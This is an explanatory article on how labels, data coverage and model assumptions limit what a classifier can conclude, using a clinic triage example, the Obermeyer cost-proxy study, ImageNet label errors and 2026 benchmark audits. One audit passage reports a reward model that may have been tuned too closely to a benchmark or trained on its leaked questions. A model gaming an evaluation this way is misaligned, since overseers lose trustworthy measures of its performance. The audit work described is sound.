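# How Data and Model Assumptions Limit What an AI Classifier Can Conclude, and How to Report Those Limits

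## What a classification claims and what it rests on

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, often with a score attached. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that look for tumours in X-rays or sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. Some are built for a single task, while others are general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, instructed to pick a category from a list. Users mostly see only the category, which reads like a statement of fact ("this message is urgent") but is an inference from past examples. The quality of that inference is limited by the categories people recorded for those examples, the range of cases the examples cover, and the assumptions used to apply the method to new cases.

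### How people build a classifier

A hypothetical clinic wants software to pick out the urgent messages that patients send through its online portal. Real clinics have the same need. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* reports a 157% rise in portal messages to physicians over pre-pandemic levels, and staff still have to read each message to judge its urgency. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* suggests that software could route messages about acute changes of vision to clinicians, but adds that the software's accuracy and safety need further validation in live settings.

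Classification starts with a choice of categories. The clinic uses two, urgent and not urgent. Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024) used three in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, with "emergent" above "urgent". A two-category system cannot express that distinction, however good it is.

Next, someone collects cases and records a category, called a label, for each one. The label may differ from the true category. Pham and colleagues wrote 150 simulated messages to a kidney clinic and had two nephrologists label them.

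An algorithm then fits the model by using labelled cases, called the training data, to set its internal numbers so that messages resembling past urgent ones get high scores. The builders hold back other labelled cases, called the test data, to measure performance on messages not used in training. Builders may also use a language model without fitting it to the particular task, as Pham and colleagues did when they submitted their messages to ChatGPT-4. But people still chose the categories, and the nephrologists' labels still determined which answers counted as right.

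Last, a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the score is a probability $p$ that a message is urgent, that a missed urgent message does harm $M$, and that a false alarm costs $F$ in wasted staff time. Passing the message over costs $pM$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)F$, so flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the clinic counts a miss as nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The messages don't determine that figure, so somebody has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Leaving a default of 50% in place treats the two errors as equally bad.

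The calculation only works if the system's confidence is calibrated. Confidence is the probability that a system gives to its own answer, whether computed or stated in words. It is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. ASystem can be calibrated and still be useless. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows this with a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency. If 5% of the clinic's messages are urgent, a program that gives every message a 5% chance of urgency is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help separate the urgent messages from the rest.

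### What 94.75% accuracy leaves open

The clinic receives 10,000 messages a week, and 500 of them are urgent. That share, 5%, is the base rate: the share of all cases that truly belong to a category. The system's sensitivity, the share of truly urgent messages that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-urgent messages that it correctly passes, is 95%. A week's work then looks like this:

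| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "urgent" | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Passed as "not urgent" | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The system labels 9,475 of 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%, but its two labels are not equally reliable. Only 450 of the 925 messages marked "urgent" are urgent, or 48.6%, though a nurse could reasonably assume from the overall accuracy that the mark is right about 95% of the time. The "not urgent" label is much more reliable than the overall accuracy, with about one in 180 of those messages labeled wrongly.

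The reason is that non-urgent messages outnumber urgent ones nineteen to one, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the rest. In general, with base rate $b$,

$$P(\text{urgent}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times b}{\text{sensitivity}\times b+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-b)}.$$

Move the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to an emergency line where half the messages are urgent, and 94.7% of its flags are right. Move it to a clinic where 1% are urgent and the figure drops to 15.4%. (In practice sensitivity and specificity tend to shift too when the mix of patients changes, so even these figures are somewhat idealised.)

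Accuracy can also be misleading when one class is rare. A rule that labeled every message non-urgent would be right 95% of the time, a quarter of a percentage point more than the clinic's system, but it would miss all 500 urgent messages. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, gives a more extreme example in which there are 1,000 diseased patients and 1,000,000 healthy ones, and calling everyone healthy is correct 99.9% of the time.

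The clinic's system can still be useful despite these limits. Staff who read 925 messages first will find 90% of the urgent ones there, and if a miss really is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, 475 false alarms are acceptable. But it is a mistake to treat a figure about the whole system as the support for one label.

The 48.6% is also an average, taken over all flagged messages. With the threshold at 5%, a message that scores 6% and a message that scores 97% both get the label "urgent". *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical cancer diagnoses where the model returns "no cancer" both times but is much more confident in one. Nearly identical scores can also get opposite labels. According to *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, moving a prediction from 0.0001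 below the threshold to 0.0001 above it changes the accuracy count by a full case.

### Why the best possible rule still errs

For most problems of this sort, more data and a better model cannot reduce the errors to zero. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in a year with identical recorded features: the same words about a tight chest, the same age band, and the same history. Of these, 300 come from patients who need help at once and 700 from patients who pulled a muscle. A rule that uses only the recorded features cannot distinguish between the two groups. Marking every message "not urgent" produces 300 errors, marking every message "urgent" produces 700, and choosing at random produces a number in between, on average.

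The Bayes classifier is the rule that always takes the better option: for each input $x$ it picks the category with the highest true probability given $x$. No rule that uses the same features makes fewer errors on average. Its own error rate, the Bayes error, is the average over all inputs of the probability that even the likeliest category is wrong:

$$\text{Bayes error}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\,\right].$$

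Each of the 1,000 chest messages contributes a 30% chance of error. This error floor depends on the recorded features rather than on the patients themselves, so a nurse who phones and asks one more question may get below it. The floor also counts misses and false alarms equally. A clinic that is more worried about misses will accept more errors overall than the Bayes classifier makes in order to miss fewer cases.

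Researchers estimate the floor from data because using the Bayes classifier requires the true probability distributions, which people rarely have for real problems (*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, 2025). *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) compared such estimates with the error rates of the best classifiers on standard benchmarks. If a classifier appears to beat the floor, there is reason to suspect either the estimate or the test. The 2022 paper also found that label errors tended to make its estimate inaccurate, and it modified the method to correct for them.

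### Labels, coverage and assumptions

Real systems do worse than the Bayes classifier because they have to approximate the true probabilities from the data people recorded. This approximation can fail in three places.

The labels may not record what the user wants to know. *Unseen Insights* analysed real messages from eye patients but could not verify how urgent any thread was, because nothing linked the messages to what happened afterwards in the clinic. To train on such messages, a developer would need a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the real one, such as whether the patient got an appointment the same day. But getting a same-day appointment depends on whether a slot was free as well as on how urgent the patient's problem was.

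The data may also contain too few cases of some kind. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is more common in older patients. A dataset may therefore include few younger patients, and a model trained on it may make more errors on them.

Finally there are the model's assumptions, meaning what the method takes for granted about how inputs relate to categories before it sees any data. A method that can only draw straight boundaries will draw one whether or not the true boundary bends. (More data helps with some of the resulting uncertainty and not with the rest, a distinction that comes up again with the model's assumptions.)

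A good test score does not rule these problems out. Builders usually take the test data from the same records as the training data, so both contain the same faulty labels and the same gaps. The clinic's 94.75% measures only agreement with the recorded labels on messages like those already in the file. NIST's *Map*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on managing AI risk, warns that developers may choose datasets because they are accessible rather than because they suit the purpose. It asks organisations to document their proxies and assumptions.

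### Whether the system itself must be aware of its limits

Many researchers hold that a classifier ought to be aware of these limits. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* cites a medical definition of uncertainty as a mental state in which a person is subjectively aware of their own ignorance. For a classifier, "aware" means only that the system has information about how well supported its output is and uses that information, for instance to send a message to a nurse when its classification is doubtful. This use of the word does not imply consciousness.

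In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also from NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) say that a system should identify the cases it was not designed for and the cases where its answer is unreliable. Their example is a classifier of bird species. It should report that it found no bird when given a photograph of an apple, and that the image is too poor to name the species when given a blurred photograph of a bird. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) asks the same of any ideal learning system, above all in safety-critical use.

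The argument for the requirement comes from decision theory. What to do about a message depends on the probability that it is urgent and on how much each of the two possible errors would harm the user, which changes. Simeone proves that an agent who wants the best average outcome, in a setting whose probabilities are known, needs only the probability of each possible state given the observation. A label gives less information than that, because many different scores produce the same label and nobody can recover the score from it. The label also depends on a threshold, which reflects someone's view of how harmful each error is. *Classification vs. Prediction* calls the label a premature decision because it takes the weighing of these harms away from the person who has to bear them.

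On a night when one nurse at the clinic can phone only 300 of the 925 flagged patients, the labels alone don't help her choose whom to call, and a random 300 would include about 146 urgent cases. With usable scores, she could call the highest-scoring patients first. On an ordinary day, the label is all she needs to decide whether to call a patient, if the threshold weighs missed urgent cases against unnecessary calls as she would.

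Physicians often object that they might as well get a yes or a no, since they must eventually act or not act. The essay replies that a middling probability is often a reason to order another test, that many treatments can be stopped, and that any necessary cutoff should be set at the point of care, where the consequences are known. It accepts labels without probabilities where the signal is strong and there is a single right answer, as in reading printed characters, but patient messages are not much like that.

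Clinicians seem to want to know how uncertain a model's recommendation is. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 professionals at least slightly agreed that they needed this information. The group was small, and its stated preference does not establish that the information would improve decisions. Developers have not always provided it. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain (decline to answer).

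But a score is useful only if it can be trusted. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that calls a doctor whenever it estimates its chance of error at more than 5%. The system wastes the doctor's time if it is underconfident, and acts on predictions it should have left to the doctor if it is overconfident. Simeone likewise shows that when the true probabilities are unknown, acting on a fixed predictor's numbers is the best use of them, provided the predictor is calibrated.

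On the rival view, somebody must know the limits, but it need not be the system. In its *Map*, NIST asks organisations to document a system's knowledge limits, and how people may use and oversee its output, so that those people can make informed decisions. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the understanding needed for highly critical decisions will probably be spread across people and artefacts. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, go further and argue that some uncertainties should not be expressed as numbers. Their example is a physician whose patient keeps returning with vague, shifting complaints that might point to domestic abuse. Whether to ask, and what to write down, depends on interpretation and professional norms. Delacroix and colleagues want professional communities, rather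 than designers, to work out how AI systems express such doubts.

The rival view is clearly right about labels. Nothing in the input of a classifier trained on same-day appointments shows that appointments are a proxy for urgency, so a person who knows how the clinic books its patients has to supply that information. The view is much weaker on individual cases. A manual can state that the training data contained few messages about children, but this helps only once a message has been identified as being about a child. If a parent writes at three in the morning, when only the software is processing the inbox, the software has to make that identification.

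## Checking what the labels mean and how many are wrong

The people who check the clinic's labels need to know what the recorded category measures, because labels with no clerical errors can still measure the wrong thing. They also need to know how often the labels are wrong about what the category does measure.

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it stands for. In the clinic, the concept is urgency, and the measurement might be the same-day appointment, the proxy label from the first section. If the two differ systematically, a classifier trained on the measurement also learns that difference.

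### When cost stood for illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointment slots. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, identified the seller as Optum. Tools like this score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

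The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. Their sample covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Each year the software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, without using the patient's race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked physicians to consider those above the 55th.

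The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the software predicted it well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

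Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

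A more accurate model of cost would not have fixed this. To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
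|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last, though all three look like reasonable ways to find patients in need. A developer who compared them on cost would choose the first. The physicians who made the final decisions corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

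The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem, but weaker evidence about what happened to patients afterwards, because at publication the improved version was still planned for a future round of development.

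Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2020 essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus use the hospital software case to argue for causal models, which are diagrams of what causes the recorded quantities. In this case, the diagram would have to show that ethnicity affects access to care and that access affects cost. Kusner and Loftus concede that many diagrams can fit the same data, so the modeller also needs experiments or expert knowledge.

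The clinic can do a small version of this. A same-day appointment requires both a free slot and a patient who can come in. Suppose office workers and shift workers each send 100 equally urgent messages, and 80 of the office workers' messages and 50 of the shift workers' lead to a same-day appointment. A model calibrated to appointments in each group would give the office workers' messages an average score of 80% and the shift workers' 50%. To check for this, the clinic could link a sample of messages to another outcome, such as an emergency visit within the week, and compare how often it occurred in each group among patients with the same score. Emergency visits are also a proxy, but they probably have different faults.

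### Cases that fit no single category

A label can also mislead because the labeler had to pick one category when several fit. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, gives each picture one of a thousand labels, although many pictures show two of the listed things. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) asked paid online workers to check 5,440 ImageNet labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Five workers looked at each picture and chose the recorded label, the algorithm's alternative, both, or neither.

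The workers rejected 2,916 of the recorded labels, but a majority agreed on the alternative for only 1,428 of them. In 597 cases a majority said both labels fit the picture, in 293 a majority said neither did, and in the remaining 598 there was no majority. About half of the rejected labels therefore had no agreed replacement. Agreement was even rarer in a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, where the workers rejected 725 labels and reached no majority on 552 of them. If a reviewer loved the acting and hated the script, the fault may lie with the two categories rather than with the person who applied them.

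Triage labels have the same problem in borderline cases. A patient writes that she has had a headache for three days and that her home monitor shows high blood pressure. One nurse marks the message urgent because she has seen a stroke begin that way. Another doesn't, because most such messages are harmless and the patient can come in tomorrow. Both nurses chose their labels deliberately, but they may disagree about what "urgent" covers or about facts the message leaves out.

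The usual remedy for wrong labels is a majority vote, which works well against careless mistakes. If five people each label correctly 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. Voting doesn't correct errors that people share, and Northcutt and colleagues found that some corrected labels were still wrong when all five workers agreed.

Keeping only the majority label also throws away information that the clinic needs. Suppose ten nurses read a message and two call it urgent. The majority label is "not urgent", and a model trained on many such messages with majority labels learns to give them a score near zero. A model trained on all ten judgements learns to give them a score of 20%. (The standard training penalty, $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, is smallest when the score $p$ equals the share $q$ of "urgent" votes.) With the 5% threshold from the first section,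 the clinic flags the message only if the model was trained on all ten judgements.

A 20% share of votes means a 20% chance that a nurse drawn from this group would say "urgent", not a 20% chance that the patient is in danger. If the nurses have different standards, the clinic needs to agree on a definition of "urgent" or add a middle category, because retraining the model will not settle the definition. Keeping the individual judgements is still a better default than keeping only the majority, since the clinic can compute the majority from them later but not the reverse.

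Collecting several judgements on every message can be expensive. Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review a sample of ImageNet pictures, with at least two experts per picture. The experts spent 67 seconds per picture, compared with 5 for the online workers, but still agreed at first on only 77% of the pictures. They settled the rest through discussion. To save money, a clinic could collect several judgements on each test message and on a sample of the training messages. A single judgement may be good enough for each of the other training messages.

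### What wrong labels do to a test score

Now suppose that the labels do measure urgency, apart from slips that reverse 4% of them at random. A classifier that is right about 95% of messages agrees with the recorded label when both are right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$0.95\times 0.96+0.05\times 0.04=0.914,$$

or 91.4%, and a perfect classifier would measure 96%. With two categories, a clinic that knows its label error rate $e$ can work back from the measured accuracy $m$ to the true accuracy, which is $(m-e)/(1-2e)$.

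Random labeling errors distort measured sensitivity much more than measured accuracy. Here they change the labels of 20 of the week's 500 urgent messages to "not urgent" and 380 of the other 9,500 to "urgent". The file now has 860 urgent labels, 380 of them wrong, so it also overstates the number of urgent messages. The clinic's system still catches 90% of the truly urgent messages, but measured against this file it appears to catch only 451 of 860, or 52%. A manager who saw that figure might well reject a system that works.

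Labeling errors in the training data also change the model's scores. If the error rate is $e$, a message whose true chance of being urgent is $p$ is labeled urgent with probability $p(1-2e)+e$. At a 4% error rate, even a message with no chance of being urgent is labeled urgent 4% of the time. A model that fits these labels accurately will score any message with a true chance above about 1.1% over the clinic's 5% threshold, so staff would get many more false alarms than they had agreed to.

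Random labelling errors lower every classifier's test score, but systematic ones can give a worse classifier the higher score. Suppose the 4% of messages with wrong labels are all about reactions to a new medicine, which the labellers always marked as not urgent. A model that has learned to make the same mistake could score 100% on the test while being right about only 96% of messages. A perfect classifier would score 96%, so a clinic that chose between them by test score would buy the worse one.

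### Finding the wrong labels

The simplest check is to reread a random sample. If staff reread 400 messages from a file of 10,000 and find 16 wrong labels, they can estimate the error rate at 4%, give or take about two percentage points. At that rate, the file contains about 400 wrong labels, of which they have found only 16. Confident learning, the method Northcutt and colleagues used, relies on a classifier to pick out suspicious labels for people to check.

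The clinic first scores each message with a classifier that was not trained on it, so the message's own label does not influence the score. To do this, the clinic splits its file into parts, trains on all but one, scores the part it left out, and repeats this until every message has a score.

The method then sets a threshold for each category, normally the average probability that the classifier gives that category among the messages labelled with it. It counts a message as probably belonging to a category when the message's probability for that category reaches the threshold. If the thresholds are 0.55 for "urgent" and 0.93 for "not urgent", a message labelled "not urgent" with a 0.80 probability of being urgent counts as probably urgent. A message with probabilities of 0.30 for "urgent" and 0.70 for "not urgent" reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count.

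The counts then have to be scaled up to cover the messages left out. In the clinic's case they might look like this:

| Recorded label | Counted as urgent | Counted as not urgent | Estimated truly urgent | Estimated truly not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (860) | 360 | 285 | 480 | 380 |
| Not urgent (9,140) | 18 | 8,208 | 20 | 9,120 |

Dividing the last two columns by 10,000 gives an estimate of the joint distribution of the recorded label $\tilde y$ and the true category $y^*$. The estimated share of wrong labels is whatever lies off the diagonal:

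$$\rho = 1-\sum_i \hat p(\tilde y=i,\;y^*=i).$$

Here that is 400 in 10,000, or 4%. To choose the messages, the method takes the probability of the recorded label for each message and subtracts the highest probability of any other category. The message with the 80% score gets 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. People then check the 400 messages with the lowest values.

The invented numbers in this example give exactly the right answer, but real data will not. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. This is reasonable for ImageNet, where people confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players. The assumption fails if tired night staff mislabel the longest messages. The method also flags correct labels on unusual cases, such as a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. When the labellers' mistakes are systematic, the classifier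 may learn them and agree with the wrong labels, so the method can miss the errors that most distort a comparison.

In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues applied it to ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. On average, the online workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. From this, the team estimated that at least 3.3% of labels across the ten sets were wrong. The estimates for individual sets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains quick sketches.

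For ImageNet the figure was about 6%, but the experts' review suggests that this was too low. They judged 16% of the unflagged pictures they saw to have a label problem, so the researchers put the true share nearer 20%. In more than half of those problem pictures both labels applied, so the 20% largely reflects having to choose one label for pictures that fit two. Only about 3% of the unflagged pictures had a single better label.

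The researchers also checked whether models had learned the labeling mistakes. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 pictures with an agreed correction. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of such pictures rose from about 3% to 9%.

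That looks like the 100% model from the clinic example, but the evidence has a weakness because the researchers used ResNet-50 to propose the alternative labels and included a picture in this set only if people accepted the proposal. The corrected labels therefore favored ResNet-50, and they may also have favored similar models such as ResNet-18. The researchers leave open why large models did worse.

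### What the audits of 2026 found

People test language models on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions or tasks with a recorded answer or an automatic check. Builders reuse old questions, so a wrong recorded answer in one benchmark often ends up in the next. Auditors can now use many strong models to find these errors. They commonly combine a statistical screen of the models' responses with a check of the content, as *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes.

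Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, borrowed their screen from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they use, the probability that model $m$ gives the recorded answer to question $i$ is

$$P=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The lower limit $c_i$ allows for guessing, and the upper limit $d_i$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the recorded answer.

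Stronger models give the recorded answer more often when a question is sound, but tend to give it less often when that answer is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag the question if the second curve explains the responses better. They ran this screen on 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions it ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong recorded answers. Of all 874 it flagged, 81% had either a wrong recorded answer or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

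Ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the recorded answer did nearly as well, with 91.5% in the top 200. This much simpler screen is useful for anyone who doesn't want to run the full method, although by some measures it falls further behind lower in the ranking.

The 95% should be read with caution because GPT-5.4, a language model, decided which answers were wrong, rather than a panel of human experts. It did this by combining the judgements of several strong models. The screen also relies on strong models, so if those models share a false belief, both the screen and GPT-5.4 will mark a correct answer as wrong. The fitted curve doesn't resolve this, since a low upper limit may also mean that a question is ambiguous or too hard for every model.

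Land and Bikel read the flagged questions by hand and found that most of the errors came from mechanical rules used to build the benchmark. Others were inherited from an older dataset. In one geometry question, both candidate answers reach the correct 37 degrees, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps, but only one is labeled correct. Land and Bikel point out that such pairs do less harm in training, where the noise averages out over many examples, than in a test where each label is taken as the truth.

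They also found a model that may have learned the benchmark's labelling mistakes. It was a reward model, which is trained to rate answers by how well people would like them. On the questions they had identified as mislabelled, it agreed with the wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Either the benchmark's questions had leaked into the model's training data or its builders had tuned it too closely to the benchmark, and we can't tell which from the responses alone.

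In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check the instructions, files and scoring rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults. The agent reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The reported rate of major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, compared with 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in AI safety.

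These are rates of major faults flagged by the agent, not rates of wrong labels. A major fault may be an incorrect recorded answer, an ambiguous instruction, or software missing from the test environment. The agent also raises false alarms. When Wang and colleagues compared its findings with known faults in three benchmarks, between 41% and 58% of the findings matched under a strict standard. They call the 58% a lower bound because that benchmark's list of known faults was incomplete, and when they reviewed some of its unmatched findings, they upheld most of them. If half of the flagged tasks were sound, the rate of major faults would drop to about 13%, not counting any the agent missed. The 25.7% is best read as the share of tasks that people should check.

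Among these audits, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* uses human reviewers most thoroughly. It covers SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks that OpenAI had recommended to other developers as a replacement for an earlier benchmark it had found defective. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews gave a count of 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

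In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line but the hidden test requires two, so a program that follows the instructions fails. Other tests are too lenient and pass incomplete work, so faulty tests can either lower or raise a score. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% must come from tasks the auditors consider broken. The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 are faulty.

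### When classifiers agree because their data are bad

A clinic that doubts its labels can go wrong by training several different classifiers and trusting the answers on which they agree. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026) shows how this can happen. The study used classifiers to identify whether short pieces of DNA came from an adenovirus, the virus that causes COVID-19, or the earlier SARS virus. Each piece was a string of 101 bases, the chemical letters of DNA, which come in four kinds.

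They trained four kinds of classifier on 5,869 simulated pieces: one that applies Bayes' theorem to estimated frequencies, a neural network, a decision tree, and a random forest (a collection of many decision trees). With clean training data, the classifiers correctly labelled roughly 75% to 86% of 6,000 test pieces. They then corrupted the training data by changing each base to a different one with a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 0.95. Each time, they retrained all four classifiers and tested them on the same clean pieces.

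Accuracy fell steadily for all four classifiers until the probability reached about 0.75, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Beyond that point almost every answer was "adenovirus", which was right for a third of the test pieces only because a third of them are adenovirus. Agreement between the classifiers was high at first because they were mostly right, and became erratic around 0.75. It then rose again because all four were wrong in the same way, so combining their answers by vote would not have helped.

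Karr and Ruane did not foresee the break at 0.75 and leave it unexplained, suggesting that it may be the average of some random quantity. Simple arithmetic offers a better candidate. If a base changes with probability $p$, and each of the other three is equally likely to replace it, then the original base survives with probability $1-p$ and each of the others appears with probability $p/3$. The difference between the two,

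$$(1-p)-\frac{p}{3}=1-\frac{4p}{3},$$

measures how much the corrupted base still reveals about the original. It reaches zero at exactly $p=0.75$. At that point all four bases are equally likely whatever the original was, so the training data contain no information about the viruses. Below 0.75 the original is still the likeliest base, and a classifier can learn from the faint pattern that remains. Above 0.75 it is the least likely one. Information returns, but reversed, and a classifier that learns it will do badly on clean data.

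One of their follow-up experiments fits this account. They started with training data that they had already corrupted, at a probability of 0.5 in one case and 0.9 in another, and the break stayed at 0.75. The arithmetic predicts this, because a second round of corruption multiplies the remaining signal by $1-4p/3$, which is zero at 0.75 whatever the first round did. The account is not settled, because it assumes that the software picks evenly among the three replacement bases and does not explain why the answers collapse into "adenovirus" in particular, which the researchers could not explain either.

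If the account is right, 0.75 is specific to a four-letter alphabet and is not a general tolerance for bad data. For labels with two values, such as the clinic's, the equivalent point is an error rate of 50%, and for three values it is 67%. Karr and Ruane also changed the labels of their three viruses at random, but the results were too erratic to confirm the figure. The decision tree's predictions hardly changed while the neural network's fluctuated, though agreement among the classifiers seemed to be lowest somewhere below 0.75.

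Uneven corruption had a clearer effect. When the researchers corrupted the training data for two of the viruses but not the third, predictions shifted towards the third, because clean test pieces looked more like clean training pieces than like noise. A clinic that kept careful records of urgent messages but not of others might see a similar shift towards "urgent".

They tested one scientific problem and don't claim that the same break occurs elsewhere, but the warning about agreement doesn't depend on the break. Four vendors could each train a model on the clinic's file of same-day appointments, and the four models could agree on nearly every message. That would show that the file contains a learnable pattern, but not whether the pattern is urgency or the state of the appointment book. Agreement among the 114 models in Land and Bikel's audit is better evidence, because different developers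 built them and the researchers excluded models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was too similar to another's. But language models share much of their training text, so even those 114 models' answers are far from independent.

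## Checking which cases the data cover

Even perfect labels only help a classifier with the kinds of cases in the data. The clinic could have 10,000 correctly labelled messages and still know very little about how its system handles messages about children, because few parents wrote in while staff were building the file. Data coverage means the kinds of cases that appear in useful numbers in the training and test data, and checking it mostly involves counting the cases of each kind.

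### Listing and testing each kind of case

The clinic should start with a list of the kinds of messages it expects in use. The nurses who read the inbox should write it without looking at the file, since a list taken from the file will leave out whatever the file lacks. Staff then count each kind in the training data and again in the test data. They count the urgent messages separately, because sensitivity depends only on those. Then they test the system on each kind, with results that might look like this:

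| Kind of message | Test messages | Urgent | Urgent and flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| Sent at night | 4,000 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| About children | 400 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| In Spanish | 60 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |

The last column is the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval, its ends are

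$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The system caught 18 of the 20 urgent messages about children. That is 90%, the same as overall, but with so few messages the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The clinic can learn almost nothing from the three Spanish messages. Poor performance on a small group would also barely change the overall figure. If the system had caught only 10 of the 20 urgent messages about children, overall sensitivity would be 88.4% instead of 90%.

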